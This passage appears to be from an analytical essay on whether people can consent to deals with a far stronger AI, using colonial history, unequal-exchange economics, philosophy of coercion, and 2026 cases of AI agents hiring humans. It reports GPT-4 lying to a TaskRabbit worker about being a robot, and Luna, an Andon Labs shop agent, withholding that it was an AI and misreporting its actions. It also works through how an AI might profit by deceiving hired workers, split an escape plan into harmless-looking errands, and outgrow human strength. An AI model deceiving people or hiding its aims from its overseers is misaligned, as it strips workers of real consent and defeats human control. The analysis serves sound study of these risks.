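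The Spaniards also had a lot of local help. Kokotajlo notes that most of the people on both sides of Cortés's war were Native, and Pizarro found allies among the Inca's enemies. So the conquests are better evidence that a small force can exploit a divided society than that it can defeat a united one. Many of the allies expected to gain from the defeat of a hated ruler. After Cortés won, he asserted Spanish authority over his allies too.

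We can't infer from these cases how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures, but Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them made it back to Spanish territory. Albuquerque also failed to take Aden in 1513. Japan avoided conquest in the nineteenth century even though Western powers had much better weapons, partly because it quickly learned to make comparable ones.

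The British East India Company shows more directly how a trader can turn to force. It went to Bengal to buy cloth, which it paid for largely in imported silver. In 1757 its army, led by Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal after winning over his army commander, and the victory brought the company £2.5 million. By 1765 it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used that revenue to pay Bengal's weavers for their cloth.

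### Emmanuel's theory of unequal exchange

Even a weaker party that keeps its land and sells its products freely can get very little for them. The Greek economist Arghiri Emmanuel tried to explain this in *Unequal Exchange*, published in French in 1969 and in English in 1972. The term means trade in which one side regularly gives more labour or resources than it gets back, though both agree to the price.

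Unequal exchange occurs even in Ricardo's example, where England gives 100 hours of work for 80 of Portugal's and both countries still gain. Foster and Clark (2026), in *Introduction to the Updated Edition of Arghiri Emmanuel's Unequal Exchange*, cite Karl Marx's remark that a country may exchange three days of its labour for one of another's. Marx thought that the richer country exploited the poorer one in such cases, even if the poorer one gained from the trade.

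Emmanuel attributes unequal exchange to the fact that money crosses borders more easily than workers do. Investors move money to wherever profits are highest, which tends to make profit rates equal everywhere. Immigration laws keep most workers at home, so wages stay unequal, and goods made by low-paid workers sell cheaply.

In an invented example, a jacket and a pump each take 10 hours to make, materials and machines cost nothing, and owners in both countries earn 20% on what they spend.

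| | Hours of work | Hourly wage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket, from the low-wage country | 10 | $1 | $12 |
| Pump, from the high-wage country | 10 | $10 | $120 |

The low-wage country has to sell ten jackets to buy one pump, so it trades 100 hours of work for 10. If the jacket makers' wage rose to $2, a jacket would cost $24 and five would buy a pump.

The jacket factory's owner earns no more than the pump factory's, so most of the benefit of low wages goes to people who buy jackets. Emmanuel concluded that workers in rich countries, as well as employers, gained from low wages elsewhere. He also thought the wage gap would widen by itself, because high wages encourage a country's development and low wages slow it. In his view, a country that got ahead, perhaps by accident, could make others pay for its high wages from then on.

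### How large is the transfer?

Hickel, Dorninger and colleagues (2022), in *Imperialist appropriation in the world economy*, add up the labour and resources used at every stage of making traded goods. They find that in 2015 rich countries received 188 million more years of full-time work from poor countries than they sent back. They value the net gain in labour and resources at $10.8 trillion in rich-country prices. Other researchers have estimated smaller yearly transfers, including $2.8 trillion for 2012 and $3.8 trillion for 2019.

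Nobody paid these sums. The calculations generally compare real trade with hypothetical trade in which wages or currencies have equal buying power everywhere, so their validity depends on whether that is the right comparison.

Many economists think it isn't, because workers in rich countries produce more. Econlib's *Trade and Wages* puts yearly output per worker at about $150,000 in the United States and $42,000 in China, and attributes the difference to better equipment, education, infrastructure and institutions. Suppose the high-wage worker in the example could make ten jackets in the time the low-wage worker makes one. A jacket would then cost $12 in either country, and the tenfold wage difference would only reflect a tenfold difference in output.

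But if both workers would make one jacket in 10 hours on the same machine, productivity can't explain the difference. The border that keeps the jacket maker from taking a $10 job is a better explanation. A jacket maker's output looks small in dollars partly because jackets are cheap, so comparing output in dollars doesn't fully settle which case is more common.

The economist Charles Bettelheim, a fellow Marxist who had supervised Emmanuel's thesis, also objected that Emmanuel neglected productivity. Bettelheim even argued that workers in rich countries were more exploited than those in poor ones, because they produced so much more than they were paid. Foster and Clark largely side with Emmanuel and note that Bettelheim offered no data.

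*No drain, no gain?* (Reddy and Lazardi, 2026) makes the same criticism of the recent estimates, including those in *Plunder in the Post-Colonial Era* (Hickel, Sullivan and Zoomkawala, 2021). It argues that the method assumes rich and poor countries are equally productive and export similar goods, and that without this assumption the method can't be used to work out a fair price. It also finds that poor countries with a larger measured loss have not grown more slowly, and have often grown faster. This counts against the claim that unequal exchange by itself keeps countries poor, but it doesn't show that the loss helped them, since countries that export a lot may grow for other reasons.

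*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) estimates that poor countries lost $6.9 trillion through unequal exchange in 2022. Differences in productivity account for about three quarters of this estimate, though the remaining $1.7 trillion is still large.

Nievas and Piketty's *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (2025) reconstructs the world's balance of payments since 1800. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's critique, *Uneven Development Without Social Relations*, the paper finds that net transfers went from poor regions to rich ones between 1800 and 1914, and have gone the other way since 1970. The critique argues that the earlier transfers reflected British dominance and were not its main cause. If so, better prices alone would have done little to protect the colonies.

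### How a good deal can leave people weaker

Dealings between people and an AI could be far more unequal than anything Emmanuel described. In the earlier example of designs and deliveries, the person trades an hour of work for three minutes of the AI's. The person still gains from the deal, and the gap in hours comes entirely from the difference in productivity. A very unequal exchange of hours therefore doesn't show that an AI has wronged anyone or left them poorer.

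What each side does with its gains could still matter. Suppose people start with a strength of 100 and an AI with 60, where strength means the ability to win a conflict. A year of trade adds 5 to people's strength and 15 to the AI's. After four years they are equal at 120, and after ten years people have 150 and the AI has 210. Each year of trade has made people stronger, but they can no longer stop the AI from taking what they have.

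Refusing to trade might not help, for the same reason it didn't help Native nations. A country that turned down an AI's goods could fall behind neighbours that accepted them, and the AI would grow almost as fast if it could sell to those neighbours. People could keep more of their strength by agreeing among themselves to limit what they sold to the AI, and by continuing to make their own food, electricity and computer chips even where the AI's were cheaper.

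The fur trade is only partial evidence for this danger. Disease and immigration weakened Native nations far more than trade did, and a nation that never traded furs would still have faced both. The fur trade shows more clearly that people can be valued trading partners for generations and then lose their land within a few decades, even though their skills have not declined.

### How an AI would differ from colonists

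People whose land was too cold or dry to farm had some protection from settlers, who needed to grow food. Such land might offer no protection from an AI, which could want cold places for data centres and deserts for solar panels. Farmland might be safe for longer, unless the AI also wanted the water or the minerals beneath it.

Colonists also disagreed among themselves. Some traders married into Native families, and two missionaries went to prison in Georgia rather than accept the state's authority over Cherokee land. The House of Representatives passed the removal law by only 102 votes to 97. Many identical copies of one AI might include no such opponents. But human sympathy failed to stop removal. Emmanuel also thought that even workers with little power would side with their country when they gained from its dominance, and he gave American workers' support for the Vietnam War as an example.

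Divisions among the colonists could also make things worse for Native Americans. After 1763 the British government wanted to keep settlers east of the Appalachians, partly to avoid the expense of another war, but thousands crossed anyway. A single AI that gained from leaving people their land could hold all its copies to that policy. Several competing AIs might act more like the settlers, each taking land before another could.

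Native nations had their greatest bargaining power in the early years of the trade, when Europeans were few and needed their help to get through the winter. Native Americans had no say in how many ships Europe sent, but people can still decide how many chips to make and how much electricity to give the AIs that run on them. They can therefore set terms before AI has grown.

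## When does the weaker party to an exchange consent to it?

The Choctaw agreed to sell their land in 1805, but debt and the lack of other buyers left them little choice. Whether such an agreement counts as consent depends partly on what would have happened if they had refused. The same difficulty arises with an AI. It employs people if they consent to work for it and coerces them if they work because it threatens them, but many deals between very unequal parties are hard to place in either category.

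### Threats and offers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that words alone don't distinguish a threat from an offer, since a robber and a company selling the only cure for a fatal disease could both say "your money or your life". In the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent is making an offer, because if you refuse, you only miss a holiday you weren't going to get anyway. For Nozick, a threat is coercion only if the victim believes it and gives in at least partly to avoid the harm.

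Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what counts as normal, which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. Refusing would leave the slave no worse off than usual, so by the first baseline the proposal is an offer. But nobody should be beating the slave at all, so by the second it is a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer, which here makes the proposal a threat.

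### Electricity in return for work

Suppose an AI seized a town's power station a year ago and cut off the supply. It now offers to restore the power if residents work for it. On an invented scale, residents value their lives at 100 with power and no extra work, 70 if they work for the AI in return for power, and 40 without power.

| Baseline | Its value to residents | Effect of refusing | The proposal is |
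|---|---|---|---|
| What they have had for the past year | 40 | No worse off | An offer |
| What they have a right to | 100 | 60 worse off | A threat |

Residents gain 30 by accepting, whichever baseline we use. The baseline affects only whether we can say they agreed freely. If we used the past year as the baseline, the AI could turn any threat into an offer by first treating people badly for long enough.

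The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different baseline, which is how things would stand without the proposer's intervention. The lecture notes *Coercion* (2026) call this the subtraction baseline, and it resembles Mohseni's no-interaction baseline. Without the AI, the town would still have its power station, so the AI's proposal is a threat. If a storm had destroyed the station and the AI owned the only other one nearby, the town would have no power without the AI, and the same proposal would be an offer.

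The AI might also stop the town from rebuilding. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island. An employer offers this person a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the person would do better without the employer's interference. An AI that bought up every spare transformer to keep the town dependent would be doing the same thing. The case is less clear if the AI bought the transformers only because it needed them.

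Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) replaces the single baseline with two tests. You are coerced only if the proposer threatens to leave you worse off than you have a right to be and you have no reasonable alternative to giving in. Residents with enough solar panels would therefore not be coerced, even by the AI that stole their power station. After the storm, Wertheimer's answer would depend on whether the AI owed the town any electricity.

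The economist Friedrich Hayek gave more weight to dependence. According to *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, he held that setting terms for a service is coercion only if the service is crucial to someone's existence or to what they most value. By that standard, a town's only power supplier could coerce residents during a freezing winter, even if it hadn't caused the power shortage.

Nozick also distinguishes threats from warnings. A separate set of notes on his essay, also titled *Coercion* (2026), discusses an employer who says the business will close if workers vote for a union. The statement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to influence the vote. It is a warning if the employer would close anyway and only wants the workers to know. According to the notes, it is disputed how to classify the statement if the employer would close anyway but announces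 it to influence the vote.

In the earlier example of the person living on a plot of land, the AI would clear the land if talks failed. If it told the person this only to inform them, Nozick would call the statement a warning. The person might still accept a very low wage out of fear. An AI that gave no weight to people's interests might therefore rarely need to make threats, because its ordinary plans would be frightening enough. Under Wertheimer's account, which depends on people's rights rather than the AI's motives, the proposal could still be a threat.

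### Hale's argument that ordinary bargains are coercive

The legal scholar Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, argued that ordinary wage bargains also depend on the power to make refusal unpleasant. Property law forbids a worker who owns nothing from eating other people's food, or growing food on their land, without permission. Owners will give permission for money, but the worker can usually get money only by doing what some employer wants. Hale concluded that property law coerces people into working for factory owners.

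Workers can put pressure on owners too, by withholding their labour. An owner has reason to feed workers enough to keep them fit for work, just as he feeds his horses. Hale thought anything above this minimum comes either from the owner's generosity and sense of duty or from his fear that the workers will leave. He described income as the price people collect for not using their coercive weapons. In Mohseni's model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves people the same minimum, just enough to keep them working.

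The strength of a worker's threat to quit depends on how far production would fall if they left. If a machine could replace them at no extra cost, the threat would have no force. An owner's power to withhold food or electricity doesn't weaken in the same way. Owners normally rely on courts and police to enforce that power, so a government could limit it, but an AI with its own guards might not need courts or police.

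Hale wanted to use "coercion" without moral judgment, and did not mean to condemn every bargain. *Are Markets Coercive?* objects that this makes the word too broad to be useful, since someone who refuses to donate a kidney would then be coercing the patient who needs it. The essay accepts that property coerces people but asks how much the coercion matters in each case. It finds the coercion worrying in company towns, but often not in competitive markets with a decent safety net. A town with only one source of power would be closer to a company town.

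### Deals that are voluntary but unfair

A bargain can be unfair even if both sides agree to it and both gain. In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argues that one side can exploit the other in such a bargain by taking unfair advantage of them. After the storm, for example, the AI might ask for so much work in exchange for power that residents' lives would be worth 41, compared with 40 without power. The residents would be right to accept, but nearly all the gain would go to the AI.

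Wertheimer suggests judging such a deal by the price a competitive market would set, where neither side could take advantage of the other's special difficulties. If rival power companies would have asked for work that left residents at 90, a deal that leaves them at 41 is exploitative. An English court reached a similar conclusion in 1903 about a tug captain who demanded £1,000 to rescue two ships in danger. It reduced the payment to £200, although the ships' side had agreed to the higher price.

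Wertheimer's test protects people much less once machines can do their work. In Restrepo's model, competition sets the wage at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, and that wage might not buy enough food. An AI that paid it would not be exploiting anyone by Wertheimer's test, even if its workers went hungry.

It is also hard to say what is wrong with exploitation that benefits both sides. If the AI would do no wrong by leaving the town alone, it seems odd that making the residents slightly better off would be wrong. Wertheimer thinks such deals can still be unfair, but that unfairness isn't always a good reason to forbid them, because a ban might leave the weaker side with nothing.

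### Working for a hidden employer

An AI could also avoid a refusal by hiding who it was or what the work was for. Courts often let people cancel a contract if they signed it because of a lie about something important. But English and American law generally allows an agent to make a contract for somebody the other side doesn't know exists, with exceptions where identity matters. In 1920 an English court decided that a theatre had no contract with a man it had refused to admit, who had sent a friend to buy his ticket.

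People can even agree to work without being told what the work is for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States was producing uranium for an atomic bomb. Most learned the purpose only after the bombing of Hiroshima. But they knew they were doing secret war work, so they could decide whether to trust their government about what it withheld. People hired by an AI posing as a furniture company would not know that anything was being hidden from them.

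A reasonable test of consent is whether the worker would have refused if they had known the truth. A driver might willingly deliver computer parts for an AI, but might refuse if they knew the AI meant to use them to escape its makers' control. Hiding that purpose would undermine the driver's consent even if the AI was open about being an AI. Someone who would never knowingly work for an AI could not validly consent if the AI hid what it was, even if the job was harmless.

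An AI can also save money by deceiving the person it hires. Suppose the driver would do the job for 20 without knowing its purpose, but would ask for 200 if they knew. Lying saves the AI 180. If the driver has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the AI gains on average by lying unless discovery would cost it more than 1,800.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

The philosopher David Hume thought that in an extremely unequal relationship, questions about fair exchange might not arise. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He writes that we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing without our permission.

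Hume used "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises. He thought people keep these rules because everyone gains when others keep them too. If the creatures could never cause us trouble, we would gain nothing by respecting their property. This is close to Mohseni's result that an AI has no instrumental reason to leave people anything once it is fully independent and they can't harm it.

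The philosopher Brian Barry rejects this view in *Theories of Justice* (1989), arguing that we normally think justice especially important when power is very unequal. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls similarly denied that giving people what their threats can win them is a conception of justice. Hume's defenders can answer that he used the word "justice" narrowly and thought we also had a duty to treat weaker creatures gently. But Hume based that duty on human sympathy. An AI that gave people no weight would lack that sympathy, so on Hume's account neither justice nor the duty of gentle treatment would give it a reason to restrain itself.

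Hume also underestimated what weak parties can do. He says the creatures would have to give up at once whatever we wanted, but they can't give up what they haven't made. This let Leeson's villagers get paid in advance, but only because the caravans needed their work.

Another danger is that the stronger side may wrongly decide that others are like these creatures. Hume says that Europeans were tempted to see Native Americans this way, and so abandoned justice and even humanity towards them.

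### Would a kind AI still be a master?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that gentle treatment by AI would not make people free. He begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. A pet with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which you are dominated if someone can interfere in your choices whenever they like, without having to consider your interests as you see them. A government can interfere a good deal without dominating its citizens if they can effectively challenge its decisions. Sparrow adds that citizens' final check on a government is the ability to overthrow it, and that people could not overthrow a superintelligence. Pettit's test of freedom also includes whether people can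 look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would try hard to please even a friendly superintelligence, in case it turned against them.

Sparrow argues that people would be unfree if an AI could hurt them should it ever want to, even if its designers guaranteed that it never would. People would be free only if the AI's design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose this on a superintelligence, and warns that people's idea of their own interests might come to differ from the AI's fixed one.

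Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed to be friendly tests the limits of these ideas about freedom, and that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. People might reasonably prefer being well off under a kind master to being poor without one. But they couldn't withdraw their consent unless the AI let them.

People can voluntarily make a deal with someone who dominates them. If an AI sold a town cheap electricity and always accepted a refusal to work, residents could freely choose to take a job with it. They would still live under its power as long as it could cut them off at will. A second power station outside its control would do more to free them than a lower price.

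### Why an AI might want consent anyway

An AI that gave no weight to people's interests would value their consent only for what it gained from it. Willing workers need less guarding. They also do more careful work, as Fenoaltea's comparison of slave labour suggests, and they volunteer information that a frightened or angry worker might withhold. Suppose that once in every fifty shifts a technician notices a fault the sensors missed, and that reporting it early saves the AI 500. The technician's willingness to report faults is then worth 10 a shift. If better sensors caught nine tenths of those faults, that willingness would be worth 1 a shift.

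The other figures in this table are also invented.

| What the AI gains per shift from a willing worker | With poor monitoring | With good monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Less guarding | 12 | 3 |
| Faults reported early | 10 | 1 |
| More careful work | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 37 | 9 |

If willing workers cost 25 more per shift than forced ones, the AI does better by 12 with willing workers when monitoring is poor, and by 16 with forced workers when monitoring is good. If a robot could do the whole job for less than either, the AI would have no reason to want anyone's consent to do it.

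These gains come from willingness, which isn't the same as consent. A worker who believes a lie about the job may be just as careful and helpful as one who knows the truth. If the terms are honest, the worker's goodwill doesn't depend on keeping a secret, but this advantage matters less to an AI that is unlikely to get caught. An AI that could wait decades could even raise people to enjoy serving it.

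### Can an AI made to serve consent?

People might design AIs to want to serve them. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, imagines AIs that matter morally, are roughly as intelligent as people, and want only to serve. They enjoy their work, and nobody would stop them from leaving. Nobody threatens them, so Nozick would not call them coerced. Bales still argues that making them this way would impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves.

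Part of the reason is that all of such an AI's aims depend on what other people want. It vacuums a room, for example, only because somebody else wants it clean. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants, though even she would have some wishes of her own.

Bales also thinks it matters where desires come from. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not. A dean hypnotises Beth so that her mind becomes like Ann's in the relevant ways. The two now want much the same things, but Beth seems much less autonomous. The AI's makers likewise choose its desires to suit themselves, and it has no other desires that could lead it to give these up.

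Nobody chooses all their desires, but Bales points out that people have many, can give up some, and weren't designed as anyone's tools. Steve Petersen, who defends making robot servants, mentions labradors, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Bales replies that labradors also want many things that are of no use to their owners, and that respecting a simpler mind may require less.

Another objection is that the AI would otherwise not exist, so being a servant doesn't make it worse off. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child's life is better than never having existed.

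Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships, which some philosophers dispute. He also admits that he may be projecting human needs onto AIs. If autonomy depended only on present desires, an AI servant's agreement might be as valid as anyone's. But it would be poor evidence that the terms were good for the AI, because its makers could have designed it to accept almost any terms.

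An AI with a wider range of desires, including some it could give up, would be better able to consent, but also to refuse, which its makers might not want. Bales acknowledges that making AIs pursue only what people want is one way to keep them from causing harm.

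## How do today's AI systems treat people whose help or compliance they want?

AI systems in 2026 hire and supervise people, and in tests some have deceived or threatened people who stood in their way. The cases described here show some of the conditions under which today's models pay, pressure or mislead people whose help they need. They can't show what would benefit a far stronger AI most, because in these cases people set the AI's task and kept some control over it.

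### Who is hiring on RentAHuman?

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a website where AI agents could hire people for jobs that need a human body. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. On RentAHuman, an agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, post a task and arrange payment. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries.

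There were far fewer jobs than workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 public listings active on 20 February. Many listings had places for several workers, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, about one for every 45 registered workers. The median listing drew 29 applications, and the most popular drew 7,815. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. In Mohseni's terms, these workers are suppliers who can undercut one another.

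It is harder to say how many of the employers were AIs. The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected. People posted 204 of the listings through a web browser. Another 52 came through keys that let a program post directly, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. These last two channels account for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

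Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also post through a browser. Hiring by AIs could still be lower than this figure, since a person can use a key or tell an agent exactly what to post. Two accounts looked more like agents acting alone. One had the name of a coding assistant and posted parts of a larger job, and the other requested an urgent delivery. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind either one.

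Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a human or an AI had posted a listing. In February, the site labeled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through the programmatic channels.

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. After removing promotions, offers of services and posts that asked nobody to do anything, YeckehZaare had 779 left. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in the El País article *Hire a human* that YeckehZaare counted 676 listings (87%) labelled "human", 72 labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 labelled "other". The user or the platform sets the label, and nobody can verify it from the public data. But RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

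The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid somebody $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." But Weiler had offered the job himself to test the hiring site.

Other markets of this kind were almost empty. YeckehZaare searched two and found one listing on the first and none on the second. In August the first had no open listings and the second had four. Many people are willing to work for AIs, but so far there is little sign that AIs are trying to hire them in large numbers.

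### What the listings ask of workers

An employer who never meets a worker has to check the job from a distance. On RentAHuman, workers bear much of the burden of that checking. YeckehZaare had two people read every listing and record its requirements, and a third person settle their disagreements.

| What the listing asks for | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
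| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| A photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| A video | 26.6% |
| Use of an outside account, such as a social media account | 24.4% |
| Work, availability or evidence on separate occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

The advertised pay doesn't account for demands such as travel, photographic proof and proof of identity. A task that pays $10 and takes 20 minutes appears to pay $30 an hour, but the rate falls to $10 an hour if the worker must also spend 40 minutes travelling to photograph the result. A worker who sends a stranger proof of identity also loses some privacy, which the payment doesn't restore.

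YeckehZaare scored each of the 779 listings from 0 to 5 for how much the requester demanded, and 56% scored 4 or 5. The scores reflect YeckehZaare's judgment of what is burdensome and do not measure harm. More than half of the listings had already been cancelled, and the audit covers only what requesters asked for, not what workers sent or earned.

Listings with an agent or bot label were more likely than those with a human label to ask for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). YeckehZaare treats this only as a hypothesis to test, because the agent listings came from just 20 account names and the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't show that agents trust workers less, since they may simply turn to people more often for physical jobs they can't do themselves. The proportion of listings that scored 4 or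 5 did not clearly differ between the two groups.

Workers on RentAHuman do the job before they are paid, because the site holds the money until the job is complete. Leeson's African villagers were protected by the opposite arrangement, credit, because they asked for goods before they gathered any rubber. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" recorded no filled places. Requesters may have taken the work and closed these listings without paying, or closed them because they no longer needed anyone. One of the researchers applied for a small social media task, did it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

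Some listings sought help with wrongdoing. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted these into six categories, covering several kinds of fraud, impersonation, information gathering, social media manipulation and getting around security checks. Simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm, but the site had no such defences. The clearest cases involved people using the site for their own ends. Human requesters were doing this long before AI agents existed, and earlier studies found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved some kind of abuse.

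A misaligned AI could still take advantage of workers who see the task but not its purpose. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that paid €9 for somebody to walk slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, but someone did it. An AI that wanted to hide its purpose could divide its plan into errands like this one, and workers would agree to the errands without having agreed to the plan.

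### Hiring staff for a shop

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a fuller example of an AI employer because the same agent hired the staff and then managed them for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the shop. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The shop opened on 1 April 2026.

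Andon Labs' agents had bought human labour before. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents running its vending machines could ask its staff to restock them for a fee. A shop needed its own workers to assemble furniture, fill shelves and keep it open.

Luna advertised the jobs and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* reports three employees before the dismissal.

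Accounts differ on how open Luna was with applicants about being an AI. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Luna didn't volunteer the fact but didn't hide it either, and that many applicants thought throughout that they were talking to a person. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. But daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon Labs' own account, says Luna deliberately withheld the fact when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone.

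According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna said it didn't disclose in the job advertisement that it was an AI because doing so would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants". This is an instrumental reason for withholding the truth. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be inaccurate, but this one fits what Luna did, since it left the fact out when that helped with recruiting and told the truth at least once when the subject came up.

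### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

An earlier model did lie to a worker who asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center tested whether an early version could carry out tasks in the world. One task required getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to ask for help.

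The worker asked whether the model was a robot, since it couldn't solve the puzzle itself. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

GPT-4 had more help than retellings often suggest, since a researcher operated the web browser for it and pointed it towards TaskRabbit. The test shows that a model could produce a lie that served its task and that a person might believe it. One exchange can't show how often GPT-4 would have lied or whether models have become more honest since. Luna gained little by misleading an applicant who had already noticed something odd, whereas GPT-4 might have failed its task if it had told the truth.

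### Watching the staff

Luna watches the shop through security cameras. Success magazine reports that Luna updated the employee handbook after seeing footage of a worker checking their phone during a slow hour. It also reports that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than the man it had hired, but this is unconfirmed, and with so few employees the gap could have many explanations.

In another incident, an employee working alone told Luna they were stepping out. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, Luna's reply began "STOP, please do not leave" and told the employee to come straight back if they had already gone. Luna then checked the front-door camera, found the shop open and empty, and reported a significant performance issue to what it calls the Board. Many human managers would also have objected to an open shop with nobody in it, but Luna could check immediately and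 with almost no effort whether the employee had obeyed.

OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store. The entry's summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. It also mentions an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. The Next Web describes this as a search for a painter that apparently went wrong in a location menu.

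Some false statements help an AI, while others are only mistakes. GPT-4's claim to have poor eyesight was useful to it, but an agent in an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic had no obvious use for its claim to be a human in a blue blazer. A more reliable model would make fewer mistakes but could become better at useful lies.

Dealing with people was also slow for Luna, despite its cameras. Two visitors who tried to buy mugs in June found Luna offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorised to take their money. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and then the mugs arrived broken. Here the AI caused the delay, because payment links failed and Luna sometimes didn't reply.

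### A dismissal that staff prompted

Luna was lenient to the point of neglect, although it could also have used its cameras and time records to discipline workers. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and opened the shop 68 minutes late one Sunday. Luna's own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and for reduced hours or dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna had lost track of the handbook, and it formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's summary of reporting by The Decoder.

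The employee's lateness continued until Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna then proposed a documented verbal warning, noting that it had no earlier formal step on file. A staff member replied that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline, and asked Luna to consider whether this was really the right place for the employee. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted that this was a leading question, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, which relays an account in TIME. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

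Some details remain in dispute. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which seems to conflict with Luna's own note that it had no formal step on file. The Next Web also identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* quotes a 14 August post by Andon Labs that names Claude Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs was in the best position to know.

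The same post claimed that most models would have made the same decision. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven top models. If those replays included the leading question, agreement among the models would mainly show that they respond to the same hint. Replaying the case without the question, or with a hint that the employee deserved another chance, would be more informative.

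The company's blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), calls the dismissal "a single event" and acknowledges that staff had to remind Luna to act. Petersson argues that the experiment didn't show an AI being more ruthless than a human boss, who would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna was also lenient in July, when it was running on a later model, Claude Fable 5. An employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue".

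Luna's leniency is weak evidence that AIs will make kind employers. Luna told the employee not to worry when they wrote to say they would be late, but it also agreed when its owners hinted that the employee should be let go. One explanation is that the model tends to go along with whoever is writing to it. If so, how such an AI treated its workers would depend less on its attitude to them than on who gave it instructions.

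Petersson also warns that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and to pursue goals. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, and Andon Labs partly blames soft management. A developer trying to fix this would have a commercial reason to make Luna stricter. It would also want to fix Luna's memory, and an agent that had the same cameras and remembered every late arrival could manage staff very differently.

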